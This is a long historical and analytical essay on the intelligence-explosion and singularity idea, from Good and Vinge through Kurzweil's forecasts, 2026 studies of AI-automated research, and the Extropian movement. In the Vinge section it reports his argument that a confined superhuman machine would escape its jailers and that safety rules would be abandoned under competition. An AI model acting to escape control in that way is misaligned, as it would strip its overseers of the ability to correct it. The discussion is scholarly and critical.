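In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann talked with his friend Stanislaw Ulam about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote in a 1958 tribute, a year after von Neumann's death, that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value, as 1/*x* does when *x* reaches zero. In Ulam's short account, von Neumann gives no date for the singularity and no cause beyond progress itself.

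### Good's last invention

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, proposed what could cause an intelligence explosion. Turing had said in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces Good's own idea to 1959, but the version people quote comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965.

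Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

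There is good reason to think that each machine could design a better one. If people can build a machine of a certain quality, a better designer should be able to improve on it, and the improved machine will be a better designer still. But Good compared his machine with one clever man, while thousands of people work together to produce computers. A machine could outperform each of them and still add little to what they achieve as a group. Good also didn't say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and whether there is an explosion depends on both.

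Good wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He nevertheless opened the essay by claiming that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also expected it to contain artificial neural circuitry, as today's leading AI systems do. In a 1998 note that James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

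### When growth becomes infinite

Suppose the level of intelligence, *I*, grows according to d*I*/d*t* = *kI*ᵖ. Here *k* sets the initial pace, and *p* measures how strongly a rise in intelligence speeds up the next rise. Dividing by *I* gives the percentage growth rate, *kI*ᵖ⁻¹. If *p* is below 1, this rate falls as *I* rises, though intelligence keeps growing. If *p* is exactly 1, the rate stays at *k* and growth is exponential. If *p* is above 1, the rate rises with *I*, and intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date. Starting from *I* = 1, that date is 1/((*p* − 1)*k*) years away.

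Suppose *k* is 0.1, so that intelligence at first grows by 10 per cent a year. When *p* is one half, *I* = (1 + 0.05*t*)². Intelligence reaches 2.1 after nine years and 4 after twenty, by which time growth has slowed to 5 per cent a year. When *p* is 1, intelligence reaches 2.5 after nine years and 7.4 after twenty. When *p* is 2, *I* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), which doubles in five years, reaches 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9, and is infinite after ten. But all three curves are at about 1.1 after the first year, so it would be hard to tell from early data which one the world was following.

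Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a physical version in 1985. Engineers were doubling the speed of computers about every two years. If machines took over the engineering, each doubling would also make the engineers twice as fast. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so the speed would become infinite after four years in total.

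Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on each round taking less time than the last, with no lower limit. Suppose no round can take less than a month, because a factory has to make the new chips. The first five doublings then take 46.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Speed would grow about 4,000-fold a year but would never become infinite. Ord proves that speed stays finite in this way however large the improvement in each round. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. If the equation reaches infinity, the model must stop matching reality at some earlier point.

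Growth can also be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a fixed date, as when d*I*/d*t* = *kI* log *I*. Ray Kurzweil, best known for his law of accelerating returns, preferred this form because he did not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

One real quantity did follow the equation with *p* close to 2 for a long time. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in *Science*. They had fitted it to estimates covering about two thousand years:

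*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

When the year *t* reaches 2026.87, the population *N* becomes infinite. That date is Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday. He and his co-authors were at least partly joking, but they also argued that people who can communicate act together against nature, so a larger population is better at keeping its members alive. The economist Michael Kremer later found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size for most of the past million years.

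The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, not far above the actual 6.1 billion. It gives about 27 billion for the start of 2020, when there were 7.8 billion, and about 205 billion for the start of 2026, when there were a little over 8 billion. The failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and had fallen to 1.3 per cent by 2000, when the formula required 3.7 per cent.

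The formula failed because families chose to have fewer children. Birth rates had already been falling in Europe for decades, but the formula had no term for this decline. It had fit two thousand years of data well, but that fit could not show how long the mechanism behind the curve would last. Anyone who fits a similar curve to AI progress has the same problem, and has to ask what could slow each round of improvement.

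### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present sense. In a short article in *Omni* in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon create minds greater than their own and compared the change to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into.

Ten years later he presented the full argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might "wake up", a large network might do so together with its users, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. The first three routes depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. To be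 more exact than the AI enthusiasts who had been promising this for thirty years, he said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought that linking people with computers was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain. He suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. Such teams later beat computers playing alone, but the programs improved until a human partner added little. So far, AI has advanced much faster than the methods Vinge expected to be easier.

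Vinge believed that nobody could predict much about the world after the singularity. He wrote that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful forecasts soon involved minds they could not imagine. He distinguished a human mind running very fast, which he called weakly superhuman, from a mind that is better in kind, which he called strongly superhuman. A dog's mind might run at high speed for a thousand years without reaching a single human insight, and he suspected that people were similarly limited compared with a strongly superhuman mind.

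Vinge did not think anyone could prevent this, even if every government was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which forbids it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also rejected Good's hope of a docile machine. He thought a confined machine would eventually escape, as would a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly than he did. Rules built into the machine would, in his view, make it less capable, and its owners would lose to competitors who left the rules out. Vinge thought the human race might become extinct, and that this might not be the worst outcome.

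Competition explains why a company or a country hesitates to stop alone, but rivals may still be able to stop together. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972, although each could have gained by building more, and the limits lasted until the United States withdrew thirty years later. But each side could watch the other's missile sites from space, and it is much harder to see what somebody is running on a computer.

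### Moravec's hardware and Hanson's objections

Vinge took his hardware estimate partly from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated from programs for machine vision that the retina does the work of about a billion calculations a second. He scaled this up to 10 trillion for the whole brain, and forecast that a supercomputer would reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers reached it sooner than he forecast. One in Japan ran at 36 trillion calculations a second in 2002, but nobody knew how to program it to think like a person.

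Moravec welcomed machines that would surpass people, because he regarded them as humanity's children. He also described how people might join them. In his scenario, a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of the patient's brain, writes a program that imitates it, and gives the patient a button to switch between the tissue and the program. When the patient can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty. Bernal had also imagined replacing the brain piece by piece, but Moravec's version lets the patient check each step. The check can't show that the patient has survived, because a program that imitated the brain perfectly would give the same answers either way.

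Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's ideas on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. The programmer Hal Finney questioned whether superhuman minds would be as unpredictable as Vinge claimed. He argued that a butterfly understands nothing about human society but often survives by flying away from large animals, including people. Humans might likewise foresee the few things that matter most to them about superhuman minds.

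The economist Robin Hanson disagreed that faster processors would mean faster progress. He argued that human progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that there might have been too little computing power to matter. Hanson calculated that even if computers came to dominate the economy and their total power kept growing at its existing rate, the economy would double about every two years. This would be extraordinary, but slower than the runaway "in the blink of an eye" that Vinge had described. Hanson's calculation assumes, however, that the growth of computing power would not speed up, which Good and Solomonoff had disputed.

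Vinge answered by reducing his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring progress harder for people to understand than any before. He thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. The next most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage complicated software. Hanson gave up, complaining that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast this would happen.

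### Chalmers's argument and diminishing returns

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine at the human level, "AI+" for one beyond the cleverest person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, unless something such as a war or a decision to stop gets in the way.

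Chalmers argued that AI would lead to AI+ because engineers will probably make AI by a method they can extend, for example with faster chips or a better program. Having children is not such a method, since parents can produce a human-level mind without being able to produce a better one. For the step to AI++, he assumed that a rise in intelligence brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligence. A machine 10 per cent better than its designers can then build one 10 per cent better than itself, and after 73 rounds the latest machine is about a thousand times better than the original designers.

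The argument can fail if the gains shrink. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that each machine could be better than the last while the series approached a ceiling. Condorcet had allowed that the length of life might follow the same pattern, increasing forever without passing a certain limit. A ceiling defeats the argument only if it is fairly low. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, define an intelligence explosion as a fairly rapid rise from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole, which could happen below a high ceiling.

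The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the gains from self-improvement probably do shrink. He pointed out that computing power has grown exponentially while performance at tasks such as chess has improved only steadily. This contrast depends on how performance is measured, because a steady rise in chess rating is an exponential rise in a player's odds of winning, which multiply by ten with every 400 points. He also cited *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

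That finding shows that a research staff of fixed size would make slower and slower progress. But Good's machines would enlarge the staff. Over the period that Bloom and his co-authors studied, research effort on chips grew by about 7 per cent a year, and the chips improved by about 35 per cent a year. If machines did the research, chips that were 35 per cent better could run 35 per cent more researchers, when only 7 per cent more were needed to keep up the pace, so progress would speed up even though each idea was harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, the study's figures imply that progress would slow, because productivity has grown more slowly than research effort.

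Thorstad also expected bottlenecks. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 80 for writing code and studying results and 20 for training a model. If AI does the first part a hundred times faster, the project still takes 20.8 days. That is less than five times as fast, and even instant coding and analysis would make it only five times as fast.

### Where the evidence stands in 2026

In August 2026 the leaders of some AI companies were saying that the singularity had arrived, by which they meant the moment when machines start to speed up their own development, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Vinge would not have accepted this, because his singularity required superhuman minds. But economists can now try to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

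Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up further improvements by more than 1 per cent if human staff and chips stay the same. Algorithmic efficiency rises when it takes less computing to train a model of a given ability. Their question is the same as asking whether *p* is above 1. A rise in efficiency affects later progress directly, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. It also affects progress through AI, because more efficient training produces more capable models, which then do more of the research.

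A modest change in one link can decide whether progress slows down or accelerates by itself. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes models 0.8 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up research by 0.5 per cent. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.9, and progress slows down. If models become more useful in research and the last figure rises to 0.7, the total is 1.06 and progress accelerates by itself.

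Cunningham and his colleagues measured capability on an index that combines many tests. They calculated that one more point on it would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimated from engineers' reports that the actual gain has been around 9 per cent since companies introduced AI agents that write code. On these figures the explosion has not begun, but they found that the gain was rising. They call the calculation rough and the uncertainty vast.

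They also describe how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, overall efficiency would only double. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results quickly, without becoming much better at most other work.

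Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) are more worried in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They report, using Anthropic's own figures, that the share of the company's research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

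Their main evidence on diminishing returns is an estimate of how fast the efficiency of AI software grows relative to research effort. If effort grows by 10 per cent a year and efficiency by 15 per cent, the return is 1.5. Estimates for three areas of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Once machines do all the research, any return above 1 makes progress accelerate, for the same reason as in the chip example. If the return stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast as today's within about a year and a half.

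This is consistent with the finding that AI is still below the threshold, which Chan and his colleagues accept. The returns of 1.2 to 1.9 apply to a future in which machines do all the research, while the 9 per cent measures what they contribute now. The disagreement is mostly about what would happen in between, and there is little evidence about that. Chan and his colleagues concede that computing could be a bottleneck. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, which sets the kind of minimum time per round that Ord considers decisive. Chan's team found no direct evidence of how much such delays would slow progress, and no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

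Two papers from October 2026 describe what better evidence would look like. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a growing share of AI in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* proposes a stricter test. Throughout a series of systems, each would have to help build the next, which would then need less effort for an equal advance or make a larger advance with the same resources. Only the AI companies have the records needed to apply this test. Cunningham and his colleagues could find no public figures on how much computing the companies use to run AI as a researcher.

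## Kurzweil and the law of accelerating returns

Good and Solomonoff argued that progress would speed up once machines did the inventing. Other writers thought it had been speeding up all along, at a rate they could measure and project into the future. The best known of them is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who built music synthesizers and reading machines for blind people before he became a forecaster. The historian Henry Adams had tried a similar projection a century earlier.

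### Henry Adams's two calculations

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), Henry Adams measured progress by the useful power people got from coal, which he estimated had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He applied the same rate to ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on a ship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving this every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He concluded that every American who lived into the year 2000 would know how to control "unlimited power". But the world mined only about six times as much coal in 2000 as in 1900. Even with much better engines, that is far short of the thousandfold increase in power that ten doublings would bring.

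*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts Adams as a forerunner of singularity thought and reports that he expected progress to run off towards infinity by 2025. That date comes from a second essay, finished in 1909 and published in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, and Adams did not derive it from coal. He divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would therefore last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and the "ethereal" phase about four, bringing thought to its limit in 1921. Adams reached 2025 only by extending the mechanical phase another century, to 2000, so that the next two phases would last 20 years and about 4.5 years.

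The method fails because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. It is also three centuries, whose square root is about 1.7 centuries, which would extend the electric phase to about 2073. Adams left it to physicists to find the right formula.

### A chain of S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only the end of this period. Before chips, engineers used electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

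Each of these technologies follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limit. Kurzweil claims that a new technology takes over at about that point, so the S-curves join into one continuing exponential curve. In a later essay, he explained that researchers work harder on a replacement when the old method stops improving.

Suppose each technology makes computing a thousand times cheaper over twenty years and then stops improving. A thousand is about ten doublings, so computing power per dollar doubles every two years as long as each replacement is ready in time. If one replacement arrives fifteen years late, the curve is flat for fifteen years. Kurzweil counted four changes of technology that had come in time. This is a reason to expect a fifth, but an S-curve doesn't guarantee one, and Malthus had already warned against assuming there is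 no limit just because nobody can locate it.

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and flat chips to give way to three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but they still make them from silicon.

Kurzweil also applied the law far beyond computers. In his account, the steps from the first cells to animals, humans and tools came faster and faster, and the overall rate of progress now doubles every decade. If the rate doubled exactly every ten years, the twenty-first century would see about 14,800 years of progress, measured at the rate in the year 2000. Kurzweil said 20,000, because he thought the doubling was itself getting faster. Neither number can be checked, because there is no agreed unit for measuring progress.

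In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the law applied to "all of technology". By 2010 he had restricted it to information technologies, which excluded razors but included medicine, because biologists had begun to treat the genome as software. The restriction makes the law easier to defend, but it also lets defenders dismiss any technology that stalls as not yet an information technology.

### The equations and what they assume

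Kurzweil's simplest model has two assumptions. The first is that *V*, the computing power a dollar buys, is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, so *V* = *c*₁*W*. The second is that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, because engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. Together, these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, so both knowledge and computing power grow exponentially.

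This does not explain why the doubling time had become shorter. Kurzweil therefore added *N*, the amount people spend on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows with all the computing power people buy, so d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*. The growth rate of *V* becomes *c*₁*c*₂*N*, which itself rises exponentially, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. The solution he printed contains a slip, since its exponent simplifies to a multiple of *t*², which would make the growth rate rise only in a straight line. The curve he fitted to his data does have the right form:

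calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 this comes to about one calculation a day, and for 2000 to about 2.5 billion a second.

Kurzweil thought the first assumption was cautious. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he again pointed out that separate innovations usually multiply one another's effects. The second assumption is bolder, since it leaves no role for the human designers and requires each discovery to be no harder than the last. Bloom and his colleagues later found that improving chips was taking more and more researchers. The assumption about spending cannot hold for long either. If spending on computers starts at 1 per cent of the economy and grows by 20 per cent a year while the economy grows by 3 per cent, it takes up the whole economy after about thirty years.

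Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He forecast that $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading graphics card of the time, cost $1,600 and did about 83 trillion calculations a second at standard precision, so $1,000 bought roughly 50 trillion, a four-hundredth of the forecast. The card runs several times faster at the lower precision that neural networks use, but this closes only part of the gap. Kurzweil's fitted curve also required computing power per dollar to double in about eleven months by 2023. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2022 that this took about two and a half years for graphics processors. Computing power per dollar has kept growing exponentially,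 but its growth rate has not kept rising as the curve required.

### Why a trend is different from an explosion

Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) distinguishes two arguments that people often conflate. Moravec assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, so *V* = exp(*W*). If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, *W* = *t* and *V* = exp(*t*), which is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers instead produce the knowledge in proportion to their speed, d*W*/d*t* = *V* and *V* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1.

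Good's argument concerns the second case. It requires machines that can design better machines, and it could succeed even if chips stopped improving, provided that better software was enough. Kurzweil's equations do include feedback, but it is mild and has supposedly operated since the first calculators. For him the singularity is the part of the curve that looks vertical to people living now, and he says growth rates will stay finite. His forecast therefore depends on old trends continuing, which they could do for decades even if no machine learned to design a better one.

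*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as a claim that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". Fisher and Severini contrast this with Bostrom's more careful position that the singularity requires existing trends to continue and superintelligence to be technically possible, both of which he considers likely but not certain.

### Milestones, complexity and intelligence

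Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration before computers consists mostly of lists of milestones, such as the first cells, the first tools and the invention of printing. The physicist Theodore Modis had compiled such lists, and Kurzweil used his data in *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis objected that the choice of milestones is subjective and that an S-curve fits them too, in which case the rate of change would soon start to fall.

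The way events are chosen for a list can also make change appear to accelerate. Suppose a writer picks the most important event from between 10 billion and 1 billion years ago, then one from between 1 billion and 100 million, and so on down to the last ten years. The gaps between events will shrink toward the present, whatever actually happened, and a writer using this method in 1909 would have found them shrinking toward 1909. People tend to make lists of roughly this shape because they remember recent events in more detail. This objection doesn't apply to the chart of computing speeds, which anyone can measure.

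In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more special cases and new theories they need, so progress slows as their understanding deepens. They called this the complexity brake. Kurzweil replied that the brain cannot be as complicated as it looks, because the genome that guides its growth would fit into about 50 million bytes once its repetitions are removed. But even a short genome can be hard to understand, because its effects depend on all the chemistry of a growing embryo.

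The dispute mattered because Kurzweil had accepted that hardware as powerful as the brain was "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. Software was also needed, and he thought the most promising way to create it was to copy the brain's design, eventually by sending billions of tiny robots through its blood vessels to scan it. AI companies have instead trained large neural networks, mainly on text, without first understanding the brain. Allen and Greaves may well have been right about neuroscience, but progress in AI did not depend on it. Kurzweil was wrong about the main route, but he deserves credit for forecasting, in a shorter passage of the same essay, that computers would learn to read in the 2010s and then go through all the world's literature. He was also right that cheap computing would matter a great deal, since nobody could have trained these networks on the machines of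 2001.

### How his predictions have fared

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By his count, 86 per cent were entirely or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided the same book into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. His *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine volunteers gave 42 per cent of their marks to true or weakly true and 46 per cent to false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through another website, the figures were 30 and 57 per cent.

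Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 predictions and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports much worse results: 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. The volunteers were unanimous on only five predictions, all false and all about virtual reality or three-dimensional images. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

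The scores for 2009 differ so much partly because Kurzweil read his own wording generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and in 2010 he cited music players clipped to a sleeve or carried in a shirt pocket as examples. He had written that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counted cameras as computers. He was also generous with dates, and considered some predictions that were a few years late essentially correct because the book gave predictions by decade.

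The score also depends on how predictions are counted. Kurzweil predicted in the book that there would be intelligent roads for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so an obvious remark counted as much as a failed forecast. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* also suggested that the volunteers might not have known about the newest products.

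Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was well above chance for claims this specific. That seems right, but nobody has calculated what a well-informed person would have scored in 1999, so the percentages are weak evidence about whether the law helped Kurzweil. His forecasts about software have been more accurate than those about bodies and materials. For example, live captions and everyday machine translation arrived around the time he predicted or a few years later.

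### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has kept to two later dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his predictions that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...", and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

Kurzweil has bet money on a version of the first of these predictions. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000, with the winnings going to charity. Under their rules, three judges each interview a computer and three people by text, for two hours each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must, on average, rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

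In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a character, but only 36 per cent of the time when it wasn't. This supports Kurzweil's side of the bet but doesn't settle it, since two hours with a determined judge is a much harder test than five minutes of small talk.

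The broader forecast for 2029 looks far more plausible than it did in 1999, now that AI does a growing share of the research at companies such as Anthropic. But "everything" includes physical work such as nursing and plumbing, and rapid progress in computer work is weaker evidence that AI will be able to do those jobs.

Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 has much less support. He expected robots the size of blood cells to be scanning brains by 2030, and nobody has built anything close. Brain implants for paralysed people only restore abilities that most people already have. A machine could therefore match human beings on his schedule without anybody merging with it.

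### The books and Singularity University

Kurzweil says he began studying trends to time his own products, because inventors usually fail through bad timing. Forecasting then became a career in itself. A press profile, *Kurzweil's law* (2001), credits *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with reviving a long-neglected debate about machine intelligence. *The Singularity Is Near* reached a wider public still in 2005. He promoted it in talks such as *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), where he told the audience that the next 90 years would bring as much change as the last 10,000. He also wrote two health books with the physician Terry Grossman, helped to start the Singularity Summits, and joined Google in 2012. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept both of his predicted dates.

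In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which opened the next year at a NASA research centre in California. It had no accreditation and gave no degrees. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* lists its early products as nine-day courses for executives at $15,000 and ten-week graduate courses at $25,000, both on how to profit from exponentially improving technology. The school later became a for-profit company and added conferences, corporate training and help for start-ups. Google gave it $1.5 million a year, which let students attend the summer course free.

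The business relied on customers' fear of being overtaken, so its teachers had little reason to emphasize that growth on an S-curve eventually levels off. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported allegations of sexual assault, theft and discrimination at the school, and said that Google had stopped its grant to the school. The next year the company laid off staff and its chief executive left.

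## The Extropians and the transhumanist organizations

In 1988, Max More, a philosophy student from Britain, and his friend Tom Bell started a magazine called *Extropy* in Los Angeles. It grew into an institute, an email list and the first organized transhumanist movement. Its members expected free markets to bring them long life, greater intelligence and the settlement of space. In 1998, two other philosophers founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was open to people of any political views.

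### The Californian setting

Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* had recommended tools to people who wanted to live independently, and Brand came to see the personal computer as another such tool. In 1985 he helped start the WELL, a computer near San Francisco that subscribers dialled to post messages. Kevin Kelly, who had edited the *Whole Earth Review*, became executive editor of *Wired* when it began in 1993. The *Review* published Vinge's essay on the singularity that winter, and *Wired* ran a long profile of the Extropians in 1994. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, complained that readers could find extropianism "in just about any issue of Wired". He objected to thinkers who treated an economy or a program as being as deserving as a person.

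Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron of the University of Westminster named this outlook in their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology". They described it as a blend of the hippies' wish for personal freedom and the free-market economics of the right. Its believers expected computer networks to free individuals from governments and large corporations, and credited entrepreneurs with creating those networks.

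Barbrook and Cameron replied that the internet had depended almost entirely on federal money for its first twenty years. Military contracts had also built up California's electronics industry, and taxpayers had paid for the state's universities and irrigation. They pointed to a different model in Minitel, the network that the French state created by giving telephone customers free terminals. They also thought only a well-paid minority would enjoy the promised freedom, and mocked "the Extropian cult" for dreaming of leaving the body behind.

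They were right about the history, but it doesn't settle how much governments should do now. The internet grew fastest after the US government opened it to commercial traffic, while Minitel closed in 2012. Still, the history is evidence against the view that markets would have produced the network on their own.

### Drexler and the Foresight Institute

The Extropians took many of their technical hopes from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular-scale machines that would build objects by placing reactive molecules in precise positions. Living cells already do something similar when they join amino acids into proteins in the order a gene specifies.

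An assembler could also build another assembler. In Drexler's example, each copy takes 1,000 seconds, so the number doubles 36 times in ten hours and reaches about 69 billion. If the raw materials lasted, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Assemblers might therefore make goods almost free, but a runaway assembler might destroy everything. Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare people for both possibilities.

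The American government began to spend heavily on nanotechnology in 2000, but mostly on new materials and smaller circuits. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that assemblers were impossible. He said a machine would need to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes control reactions without them. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. That is modest support, because a design with no known errors can still be too hard for anyone to build. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler.

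### The Extropian principles

More used "extropy" as a metaphor for the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he says he introduced the term "transhumanism" as the name of a philosophy in a 1990 essay, independently of Julian Huxley. Farman (2022) notes in *Transhumanism* that Ettinger had also discussed "transhumanity" in a 1972 book without mentioning Huxley. Both cases support Dunér's impression that later transhumanists learned little from Huxley.

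More (1991) argued in *Order Without Orderers* that people who want to remake themselves with powerful technologies must consider what should constrain them. He proposed spontaneous order, Hayek's term for patterns, such as languages and market prices, that arise without anyone designing the whole.

More published the first Extropian principles in 1990 and kept revising them. Hal Finney (1996), in a message to the Extropians' email list, recalled an early version that had "Cooperative Diversity" where later ones had "Spontaneous Order". By August 1992, in a version that the Lifeboat Foundation has reprinted, Spontaneous Order had come in, and the first principle included the pursuit of "personal power". More had changed that phrase to "effectiveness" by the time he posted *The Extropian Principles* (1996), which had five headings:

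- Boundless Expansion: more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and settlement of the universe.
- Self-Transformation: constant moral, mental and physical improvement.
- Dynamic Optimism: confidence that leads to action, as opposed to waiting for God or the state.
- Intelligent Technology: the use of science to overcome natural limits.
- Spontaneous Order: voluntary and decentralized cooperation.

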